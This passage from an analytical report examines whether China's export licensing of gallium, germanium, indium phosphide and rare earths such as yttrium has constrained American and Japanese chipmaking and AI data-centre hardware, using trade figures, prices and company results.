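| Germanium dioxide imports (kg of germanium) | 17,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| European price of germanium metal ($/kg) | 1,187 | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

The figures agree with most of the study's data, but not all of its percentages. For example, gallium metal imports rose by 127% by weight in 2025, while the study gives an increase of over 200%. Reported gallium consumption held steady, as Kumar and Kotasthane found.

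Kumar and Kotasthane take "reported consumption" to include the gallium in wafers, but it can't include most of the gallium in imported ones. Gallium arsenide is 48% gallium by weight, so 110 tonnes of wafers would contain about 53 tonnes, almost three times the 19 tonnes of reported consumption. Some of the recorded weight may be packaging or other materials, but the USGS's 2024 study of a Chinese cutoff put American chipmakers' gallium use at 94 tonnes in 2022, nearly five times the reported figure for that year. CSIS thinks total American use could be as high as 200 tonnes a year once magnets and LEDs are included. Kumar and Kotasthane's main measure therefore misses most of the gallium that American industry uses.

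The 74% fall in American wafer imports between 2022 and 2025 is weak evidence that China's licensing did damage. Most of the fall came in 2023, and it must have begun before licensing did. At the 2022 rate, the United States would have imported 247 tonnes of wafers in the first seven months of 2023, before licensing began, but it imported only 163 tonnes in the whole year. China was also a minor supplier, accounting for an average of 4.8% of American gallium arsenide imports between January 2021 and July 2023, according to Kumar and Kotasthane.

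Reported American gallium consumption did not rise sharply, so American plants probably did not make up for the missing wafers by producing more of their own, which would have taken tens of tonnes of extra gallium. American device makers may instead have used fewer wafers or moved production abroad, or importers may have changed what they recorded under the wafer heading. The wafer figures are too ambiguous to show whether the restrictions worked.

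The evidence on substitute materials is also thin. Kumar and Kotasthane list replacements that the USGS considers technically possible, such as silicon amplifiers in 3G phones, but they don't show that anyone switched because of the restrictions. Some replacements would only shift the dependence to other restricted materials. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in certain infrared lasers, and silicon-germanium can replace it in certain transistors, but China now requires export licences for indium phosphide and germanium too.

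### Germanium and the stocks bought in advance

The effect on germanium is harder to judge because the USGS has published no estimate of American consumption since 2021. Kumar and Kotasthane acknowledge this gap but conclude that consumption probably held up. Their reasons include the metal that buyers stockpiled in 2023 and 2024 and high dioxide imports in 2025.

The trade figures make the stockpiling plausible. Net imports of germanium metal and dioxide averaged 23.2 tonnes a year in 2021 and 2022. They rose to 29.9 tonnes in 2023, returned to 22.9 tonnes in 2024 and fell to 17.0 tonnes in 2025. The 6.7 tonnes above that average in 2023 would have covered the 6.2-tonne shortfall in 2025 and left almost nothing for 2026. This estimate is rough because it leaves out recycling and imports of germanium tetrachloride. If it is roughly right, stocks would have hidden the restriction's effect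 from a study that ends in 2025.

Kumar and Kotasthane also assume that the American government released germanium from its stockpile. It had planned to sell up to 5 tonnes in the 2025 fiscal year, but the USGS no longer has data on actual sales.

The 55% rise in American germanium dioxide imports in 2025 is weaker evidence that buyers had adapted to the ban than it appears, because Tolcin attributes it mainly to companies buying early in case tariffs on Canadian goods changed. But dioxide and tetrachloride are the forms that matter for optical fibre, and the United States gets most of its dioxide from Belgium and Canada. Imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in the same year, which Tolcin attributes to the Chinese ban. The restriction therefore threatened thermal imaging and satellite solar cells much more than the optical links in AI data centres.

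Gallium buyers also had reason to stock up. China's share of American gallium arsenide imports jumped to 79% in November 2024, just before the ban, then fell back to its earlier level. Imports of gallium metal in 2025 exceeded reported consumption by 6 tonnes, but consumers' reported stocks stayed at 3.4 tonnes, about nine weeks' use. The extra metal may have gone to traders or been re-exported.

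### Why a ban on one country proved weak

American buyers could still get gallium because China kept supplying their suppliers. Japanese refiners, for instance, could buy Chinese metal under licence, purify it and sell wafers or recycled gallium to the United States. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's share of American gallium metal imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to below 5% in 2025. Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia supplied most of the rest. These countries recover gallium mainly from semiconductor factory waste, most of which began as Chinese metal.

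Some metal may also have come from old stocks. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* found that the United States imported 1.1 tonnes of Chinese-origin gallium and 4.5 tonnes of Chinese-origin germanium between the start of licensing and October 2024. European traders could have bought these metals before August 2023, when China began requiring exporters to name an end user. Some metal may have been smuggled. Hart and Funaiole cite a July 2025 report from an American company that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and routing it through third countries.

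Kumar and Kotasthane recognise that a ban on sales to one country can be circumvented in this way. Their findings are decent evidence that banning direct sales to the United States achieved little in 2025, but weak evidence about the effects of a restriction that also reduces the supply to Japan, Germany and everyone else.

American gallium consumption is a poor guide to AI output because factories in Asia assemble most data-centre transceivers and need no American gallium. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide substrates in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe, but none for gallium arsenide shipments to the United States. China's licensing was therefore blocking some American wafer buyers while leaving the main producers of AI optics supplied. Hart and Funaiole consider the gallium shortage serious and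 list data-centre power electronics among the uses at risk, but they report no data centre that was late or short of equipment because of it.

### The shortage after the ban

If the ban had been the main constraint, prices outside China should have fallen when China suspended it in November 2025. They rose much faster. Gallium cost $850 to $900 a kilogram in Europe in July 2025, according to Argus Media's *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025). Hart and Funaiole give a record of $1,850 for April 2026, and Argus Media's *Argus Non-Ferrous Markets* (2026) put the price at $2,300 to $2,500 on 12 May. That issue also allows a comparison with prices in China, converted here at its rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar:

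| 12 May 2026, $/kg | Inside China | At a Chinese port, for export | Delivered to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, 99.99% | 308–323 | 550–600 | 2,300–2,500 |
| Germanium metal, 99.999% | 2,200–3,010 | 3,225–3,250 | 10,300–11,000 |
| Germanium dioxide, 99.999% | 1,690–1,760 | 2,350–2,400 | 6,000–6,500 |

Gallium cost seven to eight times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium metal about four times as much. A trader who bought gallium at a Chinese port and flew it to Europe could have made about $1,800 a kilogram before freight, which costs very little for such a small cargo. China had plenty of the metal, but a gap that wide can persist only if few traders can get licences to export it.

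Purification doesn't seem to have been the bottleneck. In China, gallium of 99.9999% purity cost about 16% more than the ordinary 99.99% grade. In Europe, SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026) reported a 28 May price for the purer grade that was within Argus's range for the ordinary grade two weeks earlier. The metal itself was so expensive there that purity hardly affected the price.

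Germanium prices more than doubled, as Kumar and Kotasthane found, but their data ended in January 2026. By May the European price of the metal was nearly eight times the ten-year average of $1,353 that Argus Media had calculated in June 2025. China's exports of germanium metal fell by about 80%, from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, and Russia received the largest share of the remaining exports. Fibre makers outside China can get germanium from recycling and from refineries in Canada and Belgium, but they now compete for this supply with every other germanium user that has lost Chinese supplies.

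Chinese gallium exports also fell, but the size of the drop is unclear. Fastmarkets reports a drop from 94.4 tonnes in 2022 to 44.7 tonnes in 2023. Hart and Funaiole write that exports fell by another 94% between 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), which reports exports of more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 alone. If 15 tonnes were what remained after a 94% fall, China would have exported 250 tonnes in 2024, far more than in 2022. The two figures may cover different products.

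American buyers gained little from the truce. A White House factsheet said China would issue general licences for gallium and germanium, amounting to "the de facto removal of controls". A year later, in November 2026, China approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since licensing began, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Two of them said it was less than a tonne, which is at most about three weeks of reported American consumption.

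Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons for the delay: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to help Chinese makers of gallium-based devices, and a wish to keep a bargaining tool. They can't tell which is right, and each would affect AI differently. If Beijing mainly wants to help its own manufacturers, for example, it has good reason to let them export finished gallium nitride converters, and data centres abroad would still get their equipment. If it mainly wants a bargaining tool, it may already have one. AsiaOne reports that American officials have pressed China to carry out what they say it promised, so the shortage has at least given Washington something to ask for. Kumar and Kotasthane's three measures would not capture this kind of leverage.

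### The stoppage in sales to Japan

A cut in sales to Japan is a harder test than China's ban on sales to the United States, because Japan is one of the countries through which gallium reached the United States. Japan's refineries bought about 60% of their feedstock from China, and the country produces only about 3 tonnes of primary gallium a year. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that Japanese buyers received no Chinese gallium for four months after China tightened its controls on Japan in January 2026. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes a narrower stoppage, covering "some gallium products" from January to April.

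Other countries lost their supply too, at least briefly. In April 2026 China exported 3 kilograms of gallium to the whole world, according to AsiaOne. In May it sent 6 tonnes to Japan and nothing to any other country. Those 6 tonnes were about three-quarters of China's average monthly exports to all customers in 2022, so they would have relieved the Japanese shortage without making up for four lost months. Chinese suppliers had also halted shipments in 2023 while they applied for their first licences, according to CSIS.

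As a rough estimate, if Japan's refiners lost all their Chinese metal and kept only the 40% of feedstock that comes from scrap, output would fall by about 16% once stocks ran out, assuming gallium is as hard to replace as in the earlier production-function example (*s* = 0.1). The loss would grow as the supply of scrap shrank.

Neither Nurmamat nor Japan Today reports that a Japanese factory closed or cut production for lack of gallium. Stocks and scrap may have lasted the four months, or companies may have kept quiet about lost orders. Without figures for Japanese consumption or stocks, it is impossible to tell. The two reports also disagree about germanium. Nurmamat wrote in June that exports to Japan were still on hold, while Japan Today found no significant change in July. The gallium stoppage shows that China can cut off a major refining country for months, but because sales resumed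 before a production loss became visible, it does not show how long that country's industry could cope.

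## Indium phosphide: export licences and the optical links between AI chips

AI companies use very little of the world's gallium, but they are the main reason demand for indium phosphide is growing. If restricting a material can reduce another country's computing power, indium phosphide is one of the most likely materials to provide evidence of it. China has required export licences for the compound since February 2025, and the resulting delays came up in trade talks between the United States and China in May 2026.

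### How a laser connects AI chips

To train a large model, developers split the work among thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results. Copper loses more of a signal at higher frequencies, so every increase in speed shortens the distance a copper cable can cover. Links to racks tens or hundreds of metres away therefore use light.

Each end of such a link plugs into a transceiver, a module roughly the size of a finger. A chip inside it divides the electrical data into several streams, often eight. For each stream, a laser shines steadily while a modulator varies its brightness, usually among four levels, so each pulse carries two bits. At about 100 billion pulses a second, one stream carries 200 gigabits per second and eight carry 1.6 terabits. At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light back into an electric current.

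The fastest lasers, called electro-absorption modulated lasers, combine the light source and the modulator on one piece of indium phosphide. The modulator absorbs more light when the driver chip applies a voltage, and it responds faster than the laser itself could switch on and off.

Indium phosphide suits these lasers because alloys grown on it can emit light at the wavelengths that optical fibre carries best. Standard fibre spreads pulses least at about 1,310 nanometres and absorbs the least light at about 1,550. Alloys of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus can emit at both wavelengths. Manufacturers can match the atomic spacing of these alloys to that of indium phosphide, which lets them grow thin layers with few defects on an indium phosphide wafer. If they grew the same layers directly on silicon, the mismatch in spacing would create defects that quickly ruin an ordinary laser.

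### From indium metal to the cluster

Refiners purify indium and react it with phosphorus to make a solid of many small crystals. Wafer makers melt this solid under pressure, so that the phosphorus doesn't boil away, and slowly freeze it into one large crystal. They slice and polish the crystal into substrates, which laser makers such as the American firms Coherent and Lumentum turn into lasers and photodetectors. Some laser makers buy wafers on which the Taiwanese firms VPEC and LandMark Optoelectronics have already grown the thin layers that the devices need. Transceiver makers assemble the lasers and photodetectors into modules, which cloud companies install in their clusters.

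Wafer makers could outbid flat-screen makers, which use most of the world's indium, but indium phosphide substrates are harder to replace because few companies make them. Chen and Mo report in *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* that two firms, Japan's Sumitomo Electric and California's AXT, make almost 80% of the world's supply. A third, Japan's JX Advanced Metals, makes about 10%. AXT, the smaller of the top two, must have a share below 40%, but it makes most of its substrates in Beijing and needs China's permission to export them.

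The average price of a six-inch wafer has risen by 250% since licensing began, to $5,000, according to Chen and Mo. That implies an earlier price of about $1,430. If each working laser uses two square millimetres of wafer, including waste and rejects, a six-inch wafer yields about 8,800 lasers. The substrate for an eight-laser transceiver then costs about $4.50, up from $1.30. The increase is about 0.3% of the price of a $1,000 transceiver.

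The quantities are small too. If each accelerator in a cluster of 100,000 needed three such transceivers, the transceivers' lasers would take about 270 wafers, worth $1.4 million. The accelerators would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. As with gallium, a shortage of wafers could matter to the buyer of an AI cluster, though a higher price hardly does.

### AXT's sales under licensing

AXT's results are the best available record of how much indium phosphide China has allowed companies to export. The figures below come from the trade publication Semiconductor Today and include AXT's sales within China, which don't need an export licence.

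| Quarter | Indium phosphide sales ($ million) | Order backlog at the end of the quarter or soon after ($ million) | Export permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 9.1 | No figure | Not yet required |
| January–March 2025 | 3.8 | No figure | Required from February, none granted |
| April–June 2025 | 3.6 | Under 25 | First permits in late June |
| July–September 2025 | 13.1 | 49 | Granted for certain customers |
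| October–December 2025 | 8.0 | Over 60 | Fewer than AXT expected |
| January–March 2026 | 13.6 | Over 100 | Slightly more than AXT expected |
| April–June 2026 | 30.7 | Well over 100 | More regular in some regions |
| July–September 2026 | 54.3 | Over 500, including multi-year agreements | Mostly in hand for the next quarter |

AXT expects total revenue of about $90 million in the last quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. It expects all the growth to come from indium phosphide, which implies indium phosphide sales of at least $71 million. The latest backlog figure includes multi-year agreements, such as one with Lumentum that runs until the end of 2031, so the jump in the backlog is less dramatic than it looks.

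AXT's managers called the licensing process "not transparent" in February 2026, MarketBeat reports. They said they had come to expect a wait of about 60 working days, but waiting times had become more variable. The ministry had also refused a couple of applications for the first time and said to resubmit them with more information.

For export permits, the destination has mattered more than the customer's nationality. AXT (2026) told analysts in April that it was getting permits "pretty readily" for American customers' sites in other countries, while applications for shipments to the United States were still pending. North America's share of AXT's total revenue fell from 11% in the third quarter of 2024 to 1% a year later, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance* (2025), and was still 1% in early 2026. An American laser maker could thus keep buying from AXT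 for a factory abroad, but had little prospect of doing so for a factory in Texas.

Coherent, which makes lasers in Texas and buys mainly from AXT, warned of an indium phosphide shortage on an earnings call in early May 2026. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, flew to China with Donald Trump's business delegation for the summit with Xi Jinping, partly to raise the licence delays, three people told Chen and Mo. Top trade negotiators from the two countries had already discussed the matter in Seoul. The delays had given China something to bargain with, although Chen and Mo report no American concession in return.

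AXT's sales more than doubled in the quarter of the summit, but the summit probably caused little of the increase. According to AXT, permits were already "off to a solid start" two weeks before the summit, and more than half of the quarter's indium phosphide sales were inside China.

### Licensing or demand

Export licensing clearly caused the fall in AXT's indium phosphide sales in early 2025. Sales dropped by 58% in the quarter when licensing began and recovered as soon as permits arrived. AXT (2025) acknowledged that some customers were building up stocks during the recovery, so not all of those wafers went straight into lasers. The recovery didn't make up for the lost sales. AXT sold $20.5 million of indium phosphide in the first nine months of 2025, but would have sold $27.3 million if sales had continued at their late-2024 rate.

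In the last quarter of 2025, sales fell by 39% while the backlog grew, which rules out weak demand. AXT had just estimated its capacity at about $20 million a quarter, so it was selling only about 40% of what it could make. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the revenue shortfall mainly to a lack of indium phosphide permits.

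By the autumn of 2026, AXT's factory capacity was limiting its sales more than export licences were. On its second-quarter call, AXT (2026) forecast capacity of about $60 million a quarter by the end of the year, and it sold $54.3 million in the third quarter. According to CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, AXT had most of the permits for its fourth-quarter shipments, but most customers faced waits of more than nine months. AXT was rationing wafers to every customer, including those in China. Its Chinese customers need no export licence, so licensing can't explain their shortage.

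Lumentum could not meet demand even though it bought its wafers mainly from two Japanese suppliers, Sumitomo and JX. Chen and Mo report that it quadrupled its output and was still sold out through 2028. Much of the shortage would therefore exist without China's licences.

Licensing influenced who got AXT's wafers. Nearly all of the growth in the third quarter of 2025 came from outside China, which suggests AXT exported about $9.5 million of indium phosphide that quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, AXT exported at most $15.4 million, because China took more than half. Exports therefore grew by at most about 60% in nine months, while sales inside China more than quadrupled from roughly $3.6 million. Some of that difference reflects rapid growth among Chinese laser makers, but they could also buy without a permit, which gave them an advantage.

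AXT raised prices during 2026, so the number of wafers it sold grew more slowly than its dollar sales. Its gross margin rose from 8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 56% in the third quarter of 2026. Higher volumes and larger wafers explain much of this increase, but AXT has also profited greatly from the scarcity, even though licensing had nearly shut it out of its export markets.

### Sumitomo and other producers outside China

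Sumitomo told Chen and Mo that China's controls had not affected its production. But a person familiar with China's photonics industry said Sumitomo uses much of its output itself, so its large market share overstates what other laser makers can buy. VPEC and LandMark had trouble getting wafers because of AXT's permit delays. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026.

Other companies have become more dependent on AXT. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that Coherent prepaid $25.4 million for wafers under a supply agreement in the second quarter of 2026. Lumentum agreed in July to pay AXT $87 million in two deposits to reserve capacity. AXT's executives said cloud companies had encouraged their suppliers to sign such agreements. These deals suggest that export restrictions do not always drive buyers away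 quickly, since a buyer may prefer an uncertain supply from China to none when every producer is sold out.

A complete Chinese export ban would cut foreign laser makers off from less than half of the world's substrate supply, a far smaller share than China could withhold of gallium. But these makers have little spare supply, and each laser needs its own piece of crystal. AXT's customers could therefore lose laser output nearly in proportion to the substrates they lost, until they qualified another supplier, which takes a long time.

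Chinese laser makers could still use the wafers, so a ban would move laser production to China as well as reduce it elsewhere. China's own substrate makers are also expanding. Yunnan Germanium, for example, is investing $28 million to reach 450,000 wafers a year. A source at one Chinese producer told Chen and Mo that exports by these companies would probably be limited even with official approval.

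### Whether any data centre was delayed

No named AI data centre is known to have opened late or with fewer accelerators because of China's indium phosphide export licences. Chen and Mo name two companies, VPEC and LandMark, whose wafer supply was disrupted. Konrad Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis told them that the material was "one of several supply chain bottlenecks" holding back data centres. His judgement is plausible, but he gave no example. A delay would also be hard to attribute to the licences, since a site short of transceivers might also lack power or memory.

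American data centres have another source of lasers, because China's restrictions apply to the wafers but Chinese companies export finished transceivers. Chinese firms hold two-thirds of the world transceiver market and supply the largest American cloud companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Some of AXT's wafers could therefore reach the United States inside Chinese modules without needing an export licence. On this evidence, licensing has hurt American laser makers more than American computing power.

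Washington may itself cut off part of this supply. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, wants to bar imports of new Chinese transceiver models because officials fear Beijing could use them to steal data or disrupt data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies told the White House they might need up to ten years to comply. The plan was still moving ahead in November 2026, but the administration could shelve it.

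American firms also warned that China might retaliate by banning indium phosphide exports, AsiaOne reports. Both bans together would do much more damage than either alone, because data centres would have to buy more of their newest transceivers from Coherent, Lumentum and others just as those companies lost AXT's wafers. Cloud companies could still import older Chinese transceivers, so the damage would grow as newer accelerators needed faster links. An industry group says the American ban alone could halt the data-centre rollout, Tom's Hardware reports in *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, but the group's members have an interest in stopping the ban.

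### Alternatives and new plants

Silicon photonics reduces the need for indium phosphide. Manufacturers make the modulators and light paths from silicon, which ordinary chip factories can process in large volumes, but they still add an indium phosphide laser as the light source. One laser can often feed several data streams, so a transceiver may need two or four lasers instead of eight.

Co-packaged optics, which places the optical parts beside a processor or network switch instead of in a plug-in module, may increase demand for indium phosphide. It saves power and could replace copper on some of the shortest links, but it still needs a laser. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) reports that AXT expects this market to grow rapidly from late 2027. AXT also relayed industry forecasts that the whole substrate market will grow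 four to six times in three to five years.

Gallium arsenide lasers can replace indium phosphide ones only on links of up to about 100 metres, or less at the highest speeds. Engineers can also make lasers for longer wavelengths by growing quantum dots (tiny islands of semiconductor) on gallium arsenide, but China requires export licences for that material too.

Copper cables need no lasers, so an operator short of transceivers could use them to connect its accelerators in small groups. This would work for models that fit within a rack, including many used to answer users' requests, but it would work badly for the largest training runs, in which thousands of accelerators have to exchange results. A transceiver shortage would therefore slow the training of the most advanced models more than the everyday use of existing ones.

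Analysts cited by Chen and Mo say new substrate plants usually take two to three years to open. A company that decided to build one when licensing began would open it between early 2027 and early 2028. Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. But the plant's existing business suggests that this capacity is for turning wafers into lasers, in which case it will increase Coherent's need for substrates.

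AXT can expand faster because it builds its own furnaces and has buildings available next to its Beijing factory. It raised $632.5 million in April 2026, largely for expansion there, and aims for capacity of about $130 million a quarter by the end of 2027. Any of that output it exports will need Chinese permits. AXT has said its plans for 2028 and beyond could include a plant outside China, and that an entirely new site would cost $220 million to $250 million.

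## Rare earths: chipmaking tools and the restrictions on Japan

A shortage of rare earths could affect the factories that make AI processors, while a shortage of gallium or indium phosphide would leave them running. The factories' etching machines need yttrium oxide coatings, which wear out. In 2026 Japan, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, lost nearly all of its yttrium supply from China. Japan is therefore the best available case for judging whether such a cut reduces the supply of chips.

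### What chipmakers use rare earths for

Etching machines cut patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Many of these plasmas contain fluorine, which combines with silicon to form a gas that pumps can remove. Fluorine also attacks the inside of the machine, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide. Fluorine turns the surface of this coating into a solid that stays in place, but the coating still wears slowly. Particles from worn parts can fall on the wafer and cause defects, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (王, 2026). Factories therefore regularly clean, recoat or replace the parts, so both existing and new machines need yttrium.

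Each machine needs little yttrium oxide. A coating 0.2 millimetres thick over one square metre contains about a kilogram. If spraying wasted three-quarters of the powder, the coating would take four kilograms. At the November 2026 prices that 王 reports, four kilograms would cost less than $40 in China and about $4,600 in Europe. An etching machine costs millions of dollars, so chipmakers could easily pay the European price if they could find powder to buy.

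Cerium oxide goes into the slurry that fabs use to polish wafers flat between layers. It removes silicon dioxide much faster than silicon nitride, so polishing slows when it reaches a nitride layer. Equipment makers consider cerium oxide hard to replace, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. But China doesn't require export licences for cerium, which is also the most abundant rare earth.

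Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets to float and move the wafer with nanometre precision, and many other tools use them in motors. These magnets last for years, so a cut in supply would delay new machines without stopping existing ones. Only magnets that contain dysprosium, terbium or another controlled element need a Chinese export licence. China's magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025 but recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December, according to Keen and Georges (2026) of S&P Global. TSMC has nonetheless asked suppliers about factory automation equipment with rare-earth-free motors, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

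Disk drives use magnets to spin the discs and move the arm that reads them. techovedas' *How TSMC, ASML, Samsung at Risk Amid China New Rare Earth Export* warned that a shortage of these magnets could reduce storage shipments to data centres in early 2026. That risk was probably small, because drives run cooler than car motors, so their magnets generally need less dysprosium, and because finished drives should be exempt from China's licensing.

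Scandium matters mainly for phones. Their radio-frequency filters contain a thin film that turns the incoming signal into vibrations and lets only certain frequencies through. Adding scandium to the film strengthens the conversion from signal to vibration. Servers linked by copper and fibre don't need such filters.

| Rare earth | Use | Chinese licence needed on 6 December 2026? | Who is most exposed |
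|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | Coatings in etching chambers and jet engines | Yes | All chipmakers, including those that make AI processors; aerospace |
| Cerium | Polishing wafers | No | All chipmakers |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets | Yes | Mainly carmakers; also makers of chip tools |
| Samarium | Magnets for very high temperatures | Yes | Mainly makers of weapons and aircraft |
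| Scandium | Radio-frequency filters | Yes | Mainly makers of phones and base stations |
| Erbium | Amplifiers in long-distance fibre links | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | Telecoms and data-centre operators |

The European price of erbium rose by 50% between early June and 6 August 2026 without any new restriction. Traders and users were stockpiling it in case China tightened its controls by requiring licences when the trade truce ended. The higher price is unlikely to delay a data centre, which needs only a little erbium.

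### The yttrium and scandium shortages

American supplies of yttrium collapsed after China introduced export licensing in April 2025. Over the next eight months China sent the United States 17 tonnes of yttrium products, down from 333 tonnes in the previous eight months, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite truce* (February 2026). By then the price was about 69 times its level a year earlier, and it kept rising. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, gives a European price of $1,087 a kilogram for September 2026, 174 times the price at the end of 2024.

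Executives at two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused production because they lacked yttrium. One of the companies was turning away smaller and overseas customers so that it could keep supplying larger ones, including some engine makers. Another company in the coating supply chain had run out and stopped selling products that contain yttrium oxide, according to one source. If these accounts are right, the companies faced a physical shortage as well as a high price. But all the sources are unnamed, and the only customers they identify are engine makers. Production of chips and jet engines had not yet suffered.

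The claim that China was delaying scandium licences for American chipmakers also comes from unnamed sources, two people in the industry. An unnamed American official said many of these firms had been buying scandium through other countries, but Chinese licence applications must name the end user. The official's "thesis" was that China was deliberately targeting the semiconductor industry, though slow approvals alone don't prove this.

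Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said American chipmakers were running low on scandium. He thought their stocks would last only months and that the shortage put next-generation 5G chips at risk. The shortage would do little direct harm to AI. If a lack of filters reduced phone sales, phone makers would also order fewer processors, which could leave TSMC with more capacity for AI chips.

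China's yttrium shipments to the United States remained irregular. It sent about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some in July, 王 reports. The March shipment was about six weeks' supply at the rate before licensing began. Some Chinese suppliers held back goods even after getting a licence because they feared the buyer would pass them on to a restricted user.

### Japan's imports in 2026

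Japan is a harder test than the United States because Japan makes chipmaking tools, the coatings inside them and rare-earth magnets, and had been preparing since 2010 for another cutoff. China began holding back minerals after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan, and it tightened its controls on Japan in January 2026.

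The best-known import figures compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2024, before China's rare-earth licensing began. TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026) reports these figures, which come from Japan's finance ministry via *Nikkei*. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026) mistakenly describes the dysprosium figure as a year-on-year fall. In the table, the first two rows use TrendForce's data and the last two use 王's. The approximate tonnages are calculated from the reported percentages.

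| | Earlier period | Same months of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's yttrium imports, January–June (from 2024) | About 785 tonnes | 204 tonnes | −74% |
| Japan's dysprosium imports, January–June (from 2024) | About 72 tonnes | 13 tonnes | −82% |
| Japan's yttrium oxide imports, January–September (from 2025) | About 980 tonnes | 294 tonnes | About −70% |
| China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan, January–September (from 2025) | 887 tonnes | 18 tonnes | −98% |

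China's export licensing began in April 2025, but China still sent Japan 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of that year. Licensing alone therefore did not cut Japan off, and exports almost stopped only with the dispute over Taiwan.

If the Chinese and Japanese figures are comparable, Japan's yttrium imports from countries other than China roughly tripled, from about 93 tonnes to 276, replacing about a fifth of what it had lost from China. Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the rare-earth company Aclara, thinks the yttrium on sale outside China is probably stock from before the controls. If so, these suppliers could run out.

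The restriction was narrow. Exports of dysprosium and terbium metal to Japan stopped completely, but those of light rare earths, which need no licence, were not seriously disrupted, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). The newspaper judged that China wanted to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. A wider cutoff might therefore harm chipmaking more than Japan's experience suggests.

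### What Japanese companies reported

Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes yttrium materials for chipmaking equipment, suffered the clearest loss. It had planned to process Chinese yttrium in Fukuoka and sell the coating material back to China. By August it had hardly any to spare for export, and it was considering closing a sales office it had opened in China in April. The magnet maker Proterial had received no new Chinese licences since the previous November. Many companies were using up stocks to keep their customers supplied.

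The effects were much weaker further along the supply chain. AGC, which uses yttrium to coat parts for chipmaking tools, reported no disruption to production. TrendForce wrote in August that rare-earth shortages had not yet become a significant bottleneck for Japanese toolmakers, but it did not name any. In November the flash-memory maker Kioxia said its production had not suffered so far.

吳 reports that capacitor makers were also struggling to find yttrium. The shortage may affect AI hardware more directly through capacitors than through chipmaking tools, because a server needs thousands of capacitors to keep the voltage at its chips steady. But 吳 does not mention any capacitor factory that cut output.

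One report does describe longer waits for chipmaking equipment, but it attributes them to a shortage of germanium, not rare earths. *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, says that Korean makers of carbon dioxide lasers can't get enough germanium lenses from Japan. The usual wait of up to about a year has grown to three or four years. An unnamed industry source said a Japanese lens maker had begun 2026 with about a year's stock of germanium and had almost none left by December. Chipmakers use these lasers to drill holes in packaging materials and to power the light source in extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the shortage could eventually affect AI processors, though the article doesn't report that it has.

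In September Japan paid 64 times as much per kilogram for imported yttrium oxide as a year earlier. Prices of other chipmaking materials also rose. *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026) attributes those increases to strong demand and conflict in the Middle East as well as to Chinese controls.

Stocks probably explain much of why the fall in imports had only a mild effect on production. At the 2024 rate, Japan would have imported almost 1,180 tonnes of yttrium in nine months, but it received only 294. Stocks and lower consumption must have covered the other 880 tonnes or so, nearly seven months' normal supply. In the earlier production-function example (*s* = 0.1), a 74% cut would reduce output by about 44% once the stocks were gone. Chipmakers might lose less, because they could outbid many other users of yttrium.

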